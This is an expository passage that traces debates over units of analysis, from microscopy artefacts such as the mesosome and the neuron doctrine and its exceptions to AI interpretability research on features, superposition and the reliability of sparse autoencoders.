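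Rasmussen returned to the case in 2001, arguing that microbiologists had not kept to any constant method. Hudson (2003) answered him again in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, rereading the same papers and concluding that microbiologists had kept to one. According to a publisher's summary of Rasmussen's *Picture Control*, a book on the early electron microscope, his broader view is that scientists settle facts only by agreeing on standard methods of inquiry. This describes the 1960s well, when osmium fixation was the standard method and the mesosome was accepted as real. It explains less well why one standard deserved to replace another.

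Nanninga followed some of this with amusement. He noticed that people who study how scientists think disagree about it too, and was pleased that Hudson had counted him as a real scientist.

### The synaptic gap under the same tests

Some of the early evidence for the synaptic gap was no better than the evidence for the mesosome. Several laboratories saw the gap in squid, crayfish, frogs, earthworms and rats, just as several had seen mesosomes in different species of bacteria. Researchers usually fixed both kinds of sample with osmium tetroxide. If it had created the gap by pulling joined membranes apart, it could have done so in all of these animals.

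Changing the fixative is a better test, though not a decisive one. Glutaraldehyde, which binds mainly to proteins, became common in the 1960s, and synapses fixed with it still had two membranes with a gap between them. But mesosomes also still appeared after glutaraldehyde fixation, and microscopists usually added osmium afterwards.

Some of the evidence for separate nerve cells, including Sherrington's reflex measurements and Eccles's recordings, came from living animals rather than fixed tissue. De Robertis also cut living nerves and then looked for the effect at their endings, which was roughly the kind of intervention Hacking had in mind. The important difference is that the mesosome had no comparable evidence. Its proposed functions were guesses from pictures, which biochemists had not confirmed.

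The synapse is very unlikely to be an artefact. Osmium would have to produce two complete membranes across a continuous fibre, at the places where physiologists already expected a boundary, and vesicles on the side that sends the signal.

The width of the gap is less certain than the fact that the cells are separate. A reflex delay of several milliseconds cannot show whether two membranes are 20 nanometres apart, 5 nanometres apart, or touching. Only better specimen preparation could settle how wide the gap is in living tissue.

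### Tools or ideas

The same cases come up in a wider argument about what drives progress in neuroscience. The philosopher John Bickle holds that new experimental tools cause the field's revolutions. He disagrees with Thomas Kuhn, who thought a scientific revolution begins when a field accumulates too many results that its basic ideas cannot explain, and ends when incompatible ideas replace them. Bickle's view has support outside neuroscience. Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* examined the role of instruments in twentieth-century physics, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, following Galison, wrote that researchers with good tools can get "a clear answer to a clear question" from nature.

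Parker argues that tools have mostly helped researchers answer questions they already had. One of Bickle's main examples is optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen nerve cells on or off with light. Researchers used it to find cells in a small brain region that start or stop an animal drinking. Press releases announced the discovery of the brain's drinking circuit, but physiologists had already linked that region to drinking by 1970. Edward Boyden, who helped develop optogenetics, has written that it had led to "no major paradigm shift in neuroscience".

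Parker's other examples include the birth of new nerve cells in adult brains. Joseph Altman found evidence of it in rats in the 1960s, using a radioactive label that marks newly made DNA. Textbooks went on denying it for decades. In the 1990s several groups got similar results with a more convenient label, and most of the field accepted the finding. Parker blames the delay on a settled belief that adult brains gain no new nerve cells, rather than on the lack of a tool.

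Parker argues that the Golgi stain cannot have produced the neuron doctrine, because both camps used the stain. He credits Cajal's idea of studying simpler systems and very young tissue, and Sherrington's reasoning about reflexes.

The point about the stain is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a new instrument settles a dispute by itself. But the stain was still important, because without it neither Golgi nor Cajal could have followed the branches of a single cell very far, and they would have had much less to disagree about. Bickle could also reasonably count Cajal's use of young tissue as tool development rather than an idea, since Cajal chose it largely because the stain worked poorly on myelinated fibres.

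The mesosome case offers evidence for both sides. Nanninga needed freeze-fracture to make his comparison, and nobody seems to have had a strong theoretical reason to doubt the mesosome before he did. But Higgins and Daneo-Moore got much the same result and explained it differently, and more than ten years passed between Nanninga's first doubts and general agreement.

The electron microscope's part in the Golgi–Cajal dispute fits Parker's view better than Bickle's. Parker counts a tool as the cause of a revolution only if it leads directly to a change in ideas, and most anatomists had long accepted that nerve cells are separate when Palay photographed a synapse.

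## 1957 to 2025: what finer images revised and what they left unexplained

Soon after Palay photographed the gap between nerve cells, physiologists found signals crossing from one cell to another almost as if there were no gap. Edwin Furshpan and David Potter, working in Katz's department in London, reported the first clear case in 1957. They found it in the crayfish, one of the two animals whose synapses Robertson had described in 1953.

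### An electrical synapse in the crayfish

A crayfish escapes from danger by flicking its tail. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (Herberholz, 2022) describes the nerve fibres behind this reflex, which run along the nerve cord and can be 200 micrometres wide in an adult. A tap on the body sets off a tail-flick through these fibres in about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds for a tail-flick that doesn't use them.

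Furshpan and Potter recorded from a giant fibre and the motor fibre it excites. An impulse crossed the synapse between them in 0.1 milliseconds, about a tenth of the delay others had measured at synapses, according to *The pannexins*, a review of channel proteins. That left hardly any time for a nerve ending to release a chemical and the chemical to act, so the current itself seemed to be crossing.

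Positive current crossed in only one direction, from the giant fibre to the motor fibre. When the inside of the giant fibre became more positive, as it does during an impulse, the motor fibre followed. Making the motor fibre more positive did not affect the giant fibre in the same way, but making it more negative lowered the giant fibre's voltage. These results all follow if positive current crosses only when the giant fibre is the more positive of the two. Sherrington had treated one-way conduction as a sign of a boundary between cells, and this boundary conducted one way without any chemical.

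Most electrical synapses are less selective. *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* (Faber and Pereda, 2018) explains that they usually conduct equally well in both directions, and that they also pass on voltage changes too small to set off an impulse.

### What joins the two cells

Microscopists took more than ten years to work out how the current crosses from one cell to the next. It crosses at the gap junction, a patch where the two cells' membranes come within a few nanometres of each other. *History of Gap Junction Architecture and Potential Role of Calmodulin* (Peracchia, 2025) counts Robertson's crayfish pictures of the mid-1950s among the first images of gap junctions, so some of the fusion Robertson reported was probably a real and very close contact.

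Physiologists had measured current passing between the cells, but better images at first made this harder to explain. In the early 1960s the junction looked like layers of membrane pressed together, much like insulating myelin. Jean-Paul Revel and Morris Karnovsky then used an improved stain and found that a gap of 2 to 3 nanometres remained between the membranes. They confirmed it by filling the gap with lanthanum, a heavy metal that spreads through the spaces outside cells, and saw no obvious bridges across it.

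Robertson had already published a picture that contained the answer. It showed a goldfish synapse face-on, as a honeycomb of hexagons about 9.5 nanometres from centre to centre, each with a dark dot in the middle. He thought the honeycomb was probably a pattern on the membrane's outer surface, because in his theory nothing passed all the way through a membrane. Brian Payton and his colleagues later found that a dye could cross from one crayfish giant fibre to the next, and suggested that the dots were the mouths of channels. Freeze-fracture, the method Nanninga used on bacteria, then revealed particles embedded inside the membranes.

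Each channel consists of two halves, one from each cell. In vertebrates, each half is a ring of six protein molecules around a central pore. The halves lock together in the gap, so ions and small molecules can pass from one cell to the other without entering the fluid between them.

### How continuous are the cells?

Some writers think gap junctions belatedly vindicate the reticular theory. The neuroscientist R. Douglas Fields wrote in *Beyond the Neuron Doctrine* (Scientific American, 2006) that "Golgi was right" and that nerve cells can form networks. James Robertson argues in *The Gliocentric Brain* (2018) that electrical synapses fit a reticular interpretation better because the cells' contents are continuous.

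This is true of electric current and small molecules, but not of the cells as a whole, because each keeps its own membrane, nucleus and large proteins. The pores admit molecules of up to about 1,000 daltons. Glucose, at 180, fits easily, but most proteins are tens of times too heavy. The cells can also narrow or close the pores, which would be hard to do with a wide opening between two fused cells.

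Even the electrical connection is a matter of degree. Suppose the voltage of one cell changes by V₁ and stays there. Current flows through the junction into the second cell and leaks out through that cell's own membrane. The second cell settles at a change of V₂, where the two flows are equal:

g_j × (V₁ − V₂) = g_m × V₂, so V₂ / V₁ = g_j / (g_j + g_m)

Here g_j is the conductance of the junction (how easily current passes through it) and g_m is the conductance of the second cell's membrane. *Structure and Functions of Gap Junctions and Their Constituent Connexins* gives a conductance of about 10 to 15 picosiemens for one channel of the most common kind between mammalian nerve cells. A hundred open channels at 10 picosiemens each would give a g_j of 1,000 picosiemens. If g_m were 9,000 picosiemens, the second cell would receive a tenth of the first cell's voltage change. Two cells fused through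 a wide opening would have a far larger g_j and a ratio close to 1. A brief impulse loses more than a steady change because the current must first charge the second cell's membrane.

Mammals have electrical synapses, though for a long time most researchers thought that only invertebrates and lower vertebrates did. *The Roles of Calmodulin and CaMKII in Cx36 Plasticity* describes them as essential for making certain inhibitory nerve cells fire in step. Many of these junctions connect one dendrite to another, so they look more like the half of Gerlach's net that Golgi rejected than the net of axons he defended.

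### Signals that break Cajal's rule

Cajal had proposed that signals enter a nerve cell by its dendrites and leave by its axon. A gap junction that conducts both ways breaks this rule, and so do some chemical synapses. Electron microscopists found axons that end on other axons, and dendrites that form synapses on other dendrites. In the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, the granule cells have no axon. Their dendrites receive signals from the dendrites of larger cells and send signals back to them.

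Impulses can also travel backwards within a single cell. Daniel Johnston, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas, put fine electrodes into dendrites in the rat hippocampus. He found impulses travelling from the cell body into the dendrites, and others that started in the dendrites.

These findings count against Cajal's rule about direction but not against the claim that neurons are separate cells, since a synapse between two dendrites still has two membranes and a cleft. Waldeyer's version of the neuron doctrine never included the rule.

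Nerve cells can even affect each other without a junction. When an impulse reaches the end of a fibre, it sets up an electric field in the surrounding fluid, and this field is sometimes strong enough to change the voltage of the cell next to it. Faber and Pereda's two best examples are a large cell that triggers a fish's escape and the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Part of the basket of fine axon branches around the Purkinje cell appears to confine the current. Cajal had used this same arrangement in 1888 as evidence for separate cells. Golgi was partly right when he said in 1906 that fibres might influence each other without a material union. Eccles was partly right too, since the electrical model of inhibition that he gave up in the early 1950s describes these field effects quite well.

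### The 2005 reassessment

By the early 2000s, there were enough exceptions to the neuron doctrine that a group of neuroscientists asked whether it still held. In *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux*, Bullock, Bennett and colleagues (2005) concluded that part of it had held up, but that it "no longer encompasses important aspects of neuron function". They mostly disputed its account of how nerve cells work, rather than the claim that the cells are separate.

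Theodore Bullock had been collecting evidence on this since the 1950s. He found that the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises and falls slowly between impulses, which affects whether the cell will fire. Many small nerve cells in the brain fired no impulses in his recordings. Eve Marder, one of his co-authors, studied neuromodulators, substances that change how a nerve cell responds to its other inputs. They can act on the axon, dendrites or cell body and can make a cell fire in rhythmic bursts, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times.

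Fields, another co-author, also described an experiment in which John Greer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta bathed tissue from fetal rats in a solution that blocked transmission at synapses. Circuits in the spinal cord and the developing brain kept firing rhythmically and together. So groups of nerve cells can coordinate without chemical synapses, at least in fetal animals. The experiment does not show that the cells had fused, since gap junctions or electric fields could have synchronized them.

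Agnati, Guidolin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Structure and Function*, go further and treat Golgi's and Cajal's views as complementary. They compare Golgi's net to the way some chemical signals spread through the fluid between cells and reach many cells at once. The comparison fits Golgi's view of function, since he also thought that activity spread through whole regions, but it is odd as anatomy, because the signals need fluid between the cells to spread this way.

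### A fused net in a comb jelly

The exceptions so far all involved cells with complete membranes, but *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) reported nerve cells that share one. The team studied *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a comb jelly, which is a transparent sea animal that swims by beating rows of tiny hairs. They froze a one-day-old animal under high pressure and imaged it with an electron microscope that repeatedly photographs the surface of a block and shaves off a thin slice. From the images they reconstructed five nerve cells of the net beneath the skin and found a single unbroken membrane enclosing all five.

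The team found no synapses or gap junctions between these cells, although the same images showed gap junctions elsewhere in the animal. Smaller sets of images from two other animals showed the same pattern. The team also injected a fatty dye into one cell of a two-cell embryo. As expected, half of the young animal's body later glowed, but the cell bodies of the nerve net glowed on both sides.

This is strong evidence, partly because freezing avoids the chemical fixation that misled people about the mesosome. Earlier microscopists could easily have missed the arrangement, since seeing it requires following the same fibres through a long, continuous series of slices.

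The finding still differs greatly from Golgi's theory, and it does not suggest that nerve cells in a mammal's brain share a membrane. The joined cells form ordinary chemical synapses on the cells that work the swimming combs, and some sensory cells form synapses on the net. Burkhardt and colleagues looked only at very young animals, and could not tell whether the nerve cells had fused or had never completely divided. Comb jellies also split from other animals so early that their nervous system may have evolved independently.

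Even other nerve nets differ from the comb jelly's. *Revisiting nerve nets*, a 2026 review, describes nets with specific, directed synapses, including one in a relative of the sea anemone whose connections Peteya worked out from electron micrographs. *Alternative neural systems* does list several cases of fusion besides the comb jelly, among them the giant axons of squid and their relatives, which form when the fibres of many cells join. One side of the squid synapse that Robertson examined in 1953 was therefore itself a product of fusion. Cajal seems to have expected such cases, since *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* quotes him as allowing that the separation of nerve cells might have "some exceptions".

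### Tubes between dendrites

Chang, Krüssel and colleagues (2025), in *Intercellular communication in the brain through a dendritic nanotubular network*, described thin tubes that run from one dendrite to another in the mouse cortex. They first noticed, in existing electron micrographs of mouse and human brain, fine outgrowths that touched a neighbouring dendrite without any of the usual signs of a synapse. They then used super-resolution microscopy, which shows finer detail than a conventional light microscope, to find the tubes in mouse tissue and watch them form between nerve cells in a dish. The tubes are about 3 micrometres long and last a few hours.

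To see whether anything travels through the tubes, Chang and colleagues injected amyloid-β, the protein fragment that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, into one nerve cell in a slice of mouse brain. It spread to neighbouring cells, and stopped spreading when the team prevented the tubes from forming. Calcium signals between cultured cells behaved the same way. Mice with a genetic form of the disease had more tubes than normal at three months, before plaques appeared, but the difference had mostly gone by six months.

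*Nanotubular networks in the aging brain* (Jategaonkar, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the tubes between dendrites as closed where they meet the other dendrite, so a membrane still separates the two cells. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Brain Cells Form 'Pneumatic Tubes' to Spread Toxic Molecules* (2025) compares them to the tubes that carry items around factories and shops, which suggests an open pipe that the electron micrographs did not show. Calcium signals might cross through something like a gap junction. Amyloid-β, at more than 4,000 daltons, is too large to cross that way, and nobody yet knows how it does. The membranes might fuse briefly, or the second cell might take in the protein at the point of contact.

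The experiment with the blocked tubes is suggestive but indirect. The tubes depend on actin, a protein that nerve cells use for many other purposes, so interfering with actin could stop the transfer in more than one way. Most of the evidence about what the tubes do comes from young cultured cells and from mice at an early stage of disease. The evidence from humans is limited to shapes in stored micrographs, which cannot show whether anything moved.

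### Complete wiring maps

To make a wiring map, or connectome, someone must follow every nerve cell in a piece of tissue across thousands of slices and mark every synapse.

John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues in Cambridge published the first map of a whole nervous system in 1986, that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and some 600 gap junctions between these cells. Before the map was published, Martin Chalfie and others had used the wiring to work out why a worm backs away from a touch on the head. They used it to identify cells that might carry the signal, then killed those cells with a laser to see which ones the response needed. The map did not show which synapses excite a cell and which inhibit it, so they had to infer this from how the worms behaved.

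The fruit fly took much longer. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and more than 50 million chemical synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a computer simulation in which every cell followed the same simple rule. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to cells that real flies use to start feeding. The simulation worked well given how little detail it included about individual cells, though it did need predictions of which chemical each cell releases.

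The fly map left out electrical synapses because the images were too coarse to identify them. At an invertebrate electrical synapse, or gap junction, the gap between cells is about 3 to 8 nanometres wide, which is only one or two pixels in those images, and each slice was about 40 nanometres thick. To find out which cells in the fly's brain share current, researchers would need better images or electrical recordings.

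In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its nerve cells while the mouse watched videos. They matched the recordings to the map and found that cells with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even across different layers and areas.

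The map alone could not have revealed this, because a micrograph does not show what a cell responds to. Even with the recordings, it remains unclear whether being connected made the cells respond alike or whether cells that already responded alike became connected.

Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026) needed the same combination on a much smaller scale in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*. They mapped 1,011 cells in and around the balance organ of a five-day-old comb jelly, including three nerve cells with several nuclei each. The nerve cells formed synapses on each other and on the gravity-sensing cells, which formed none in return. The nerve cells therefore did not seem to pass gravity signals to the muscles or swimming combs. High-speed video showed that the hairs of the gravity-sensing cells beat and stopped together, which suggested that the nerve cells coordinate them.

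### Cells, parts of cells and groups

These maps usually show where one nerve cell ends and the next begins, but not how much each cell does by itself. In the crayfish, the sensory fibres that detect a touch on the tail have gap junctions with each other and with the giant fibre. When a touch excites some of them, current spreads to untouched neighbours and brings them closer to firing. Each fibre is a separate cell, but the crayfish's response to a light touch depends on the whole group. In the olfactory bulb, by contrast, a single branch of a dendrite may receive a signal and respond to it without involving the rest of its cell.

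Yuste (2015) proposed models of neural networks as a new framework for neuroscience, because recordings from many cells at once had shown that groups can act as units. This is close to Golgi's argument from the dentate gyrus. The electron microscope could show that Golgi was wrong to think that fibres in the vertebrate brain generally fused. Whether the unit of function is a cell, part of a cell or a group depends on what the living tissue does, and appears to differ between circuits.

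## 2020 to 2025: features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers who study artificial networks began their own argument about units by comparing their field to microscopy. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They pointed out that the microscope had given biologists new things to study, such as cells, as well as a sharper view of old ones. They wondered whether research on neural networks had reached a similar point, and proposed examining single neurons and even single weights in these networks.

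### A neuron for cats and cars

Olah and colleagues modelled their claims on cell theory. In 1839 the German physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The last claim was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a bold statement could be useful even if part of it failed. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They admitted that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal.

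They defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, but added that it was often most helpful to talk about single neurons. They did not say how often a feature would coincide with a neuron, so their claim was compatible with both sides of the later dispute.

The researchers' best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at one particular angle. When they rotated an image, one of these neurons gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. The weights leading into each neuron were arranged along a curve. The researchers also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. These tests differ enough that a shared mistake seems unlikely. OpenAI also published a website called Microscope, which showed every neuron in several vision models so that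 other people could check such claims.

But other neurons were much harder to describe. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the team generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than something that cats and cars have in common. Researchers proposed a different reading of this neuron in 2026. Polysemantic neurons like this one make a network difficult to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections between meanings.

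The team also found a case where the network seemed to mix features it had already separated. In one layer, a neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

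In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and his colleagues wrote that after thousands of hours studying neurons, they had come to believe that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction in activation space, was understandable. They also reported that the field was divided, and that many researchers thought the neurons that seemed meaningful had been misinterpreted.

### Three features in two dimensions

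A small example shows how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network needs to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It could give A and B an axis each and ignore C. Or it could spread all three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point and that feature's direction, multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so storing A alone also gives a reading of −0.5 for B and C. This unwanted reading is called interference.

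A ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference completely when only one feature is present.

| Features present | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, the readings drop to half their proper size. With all three present, the directions cancel completely. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to more than half if each feature is present half the time.

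We can compare the two options by their total squared error, assuming that each feature is either absent or fully present. If each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, ignoring C gives an average error of about 0.01 per input, and the triangle gives about 0.00015, some 65 times less. At 50 per cent, the triangle gives a larger error than ignoring C.

Larger networks have much more room for this. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

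### What the toy models showed

The triangle shows that superposition can work, but not that training would produce it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this at Anthropic with very small networks. They invented the data themselves. Each input x was a list of features, and each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed this list into a shorter one, h, and then tried to rebuild it:

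h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusted W and b to bring x′ close to x, and penalised errors on important features more heavily.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively, by about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The network learned slightly negative constants in b, which pushed the unwanted readings below zero.

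The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The arrangement of features could also change abruptly. When the team made one of the five features about two and a half times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that some of the neat geometry was peculiar to their set-up. A larger limitation is that they had put the features into the data themselves. Their experiment shows what a small network does when its input consists of many rare, separate features, but not whether English text is like that.

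They also had trouble defining a feature in a real network. They didn't want to count every possible function of the input or exclude properties that people fail to understand. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular. This definition still uses the individual neuron as the standard, though the neuron may belong to a network that nobody has built.

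Researchers still use the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and describes an intermediate state in which feature directions overlap but the network leaves some features out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a language model stores its features in overlapping directions, someone who examines its neurons one by one will see mostly mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. This second network rewrites the model's activations in two steps:

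f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of activations in one place at one moment. The encoder, in the first line, turns x into a longer list f. The decoder, in the second line, uses f to build x̂, a copy of x. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Each number in f specifies how much of one dictionary entry to add. The two b terms are constants.

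Because the dictionary has more entries than x has dimensions, there are endless ways to build the same x. The training goal, or loss, is what selects one of them:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalizes the total size of the numbers in f, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions must keep a length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller.

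The penalty serves a similar purpose to Golgi's black reaction, which made crowded tissue readable by leaving most cells unstained. Golgi could not choose what fraction of cells turned black, but the experimenter can choose λ. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the copy worse. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in f, so the experimenter chooses k instead. The experimenter must also choose the layer, the text, the number of entries and the length of training.

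Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check these choices against. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single score to judge whether their autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. Instead, they read the entries, counted how often each one was active, measured the error in the copy, and tried the method on toy models whose true features they knew.

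### 512 neurons and 4,096 entries

Bricken and colleagues, who were also at Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 network neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

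In a blinded human rating, these entries scored well above the neurons for ease of interpretation. The team also had Anthropic's language model, Claude, write an explanation of each entry and each neuron. Claude then used the explanation to guess whether the entry or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for the entries and 58 per cent for the neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The entries had a clear advantage, but their explanations still left a lot unexplained.

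One entry responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text were Arabic, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens that activated this entry and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages, so someone looking only at neurons would have missed the Arabic entry. Removing the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is important evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, without information about their effect on the output. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar entry, with a correlation of 0.91 between the activity of the two.

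To test how much the dictionary captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy. The layer normally improves the model's predictions, and the copy preserved 79 per cent of that improvement. One of the largest dictionaries raised this to 94.5 per cent.

The entries changed with the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third was puzzling until Bricken and colleagues decoded the examples and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. So a larger dictionary could reveal a distinction that nobody had thought to look for. They guessed that there was an ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary summarised it. They took no position on whether a model is made of features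 or features are just a convenient description.

In 2024 Templeton, Bricken and others at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a much larger model, the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, and a separate group applied them to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to the middle of that year. The Claude dictionaries again differed with size, and a larger one had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. This work showed that the method could run on commercial models and made it more pressing to establish what the entries were. Over the next year several groups tested the autoencoder itself.

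### The same data, a different random start

An autoencoder's weights start at random values. If it discovers units that the model already contains, those starting values should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values.

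The entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, maximising the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, yet only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

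The share of unmatched entries fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine of them, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had explanations that predicted their activity well, so any single dictionary probably misses features that someone would have found meaningful.

The result depends on the kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, and found more agreement with the older kind, which has a penalty term. Earlier studies of the older kind had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also describes its training as robust to the random start. Longer training increased the overlap too, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is discouraging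 for anyone who hopes that a big enough dictionary will contain the true list of features.

The best reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), estimated for each entry how likely a similar one was to reappear in another training run. The stable entries contributed most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. As a group, they often covered the same few dimensions from run to run, but each autoencoder divided those dimensions differently.

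This makes the disagreement between dictionaries less worrying, since much of it concerns entries that matter little. But the objection still partly holds, because if two runs find the same plane and draw different axes on it, the axes come at least partly from the autoencoder, even if the plane belongs to the model. Golgi's stain also picked out different cells each time, but those cells existed whether or not it stained them.

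### Readable features in untrained networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder should not find learned concepts in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this as a check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on normal Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size, and on the models before any training.

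As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of each entry, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples had activated that entry.

The control scored close to chance, as it should. But the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones in many cases, especially among the larger models. A high score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The mesosome was an earlier example of a structure that turned up reliably but did not come from the thing under study.

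The random networks probably scored well because of the text. The word "tasks" enters the model as the same list of numbers every time. Random weights transform that list consistently, so an autoencoder can still devote an entry to "tasks", and another language model can easily explain that entry. Heap and colleagues also showed in small experiments that a random network can preserve sparse structure in its input, and perhaps strengthen it.

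They did find a difference in what the entries responded to. In the random networks, entries at every depth tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these entries were still easy to explain. For example, one entry in the largest trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

This agrees better with the 2023 work than the paper's title suggests. Bricken and colleagues had already tried their method on a model with shuffled weights. They found many entries for single words such as "file", could make little sense of most of the others, and concluded that training had created richer structure. Heap and colleagues do not dispute that. They write that autoencoders may well capture learned computation, but they object that average scores hide the difference. They ask researchers to run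 the same test routinely on a random network. Without that comparison, readable entries are weak evidence about the model.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues had hoped that small dictionaries summarized one ideal set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They defined canonical units as a unique, complete set of units that cannot be broken into smaller parts.

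To test for completeness, the researchers moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the copy of the activations improved, the entry had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the copy got worse, the smaller dictionary already had something similar, and the copy now included it twice. The smallest dictionary was missing some things entirely. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close relative in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

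Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes separately, with three of each. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then needs two active entries. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has activation 1, the penalty applies to a total activation of 2. A single entry for "blue square", pointing along the diagonal between them, can represent the same blue square with an activation of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours learning nine combinations instead of the six separate colours and shapes, even if the model never treats a blue square as a unit.

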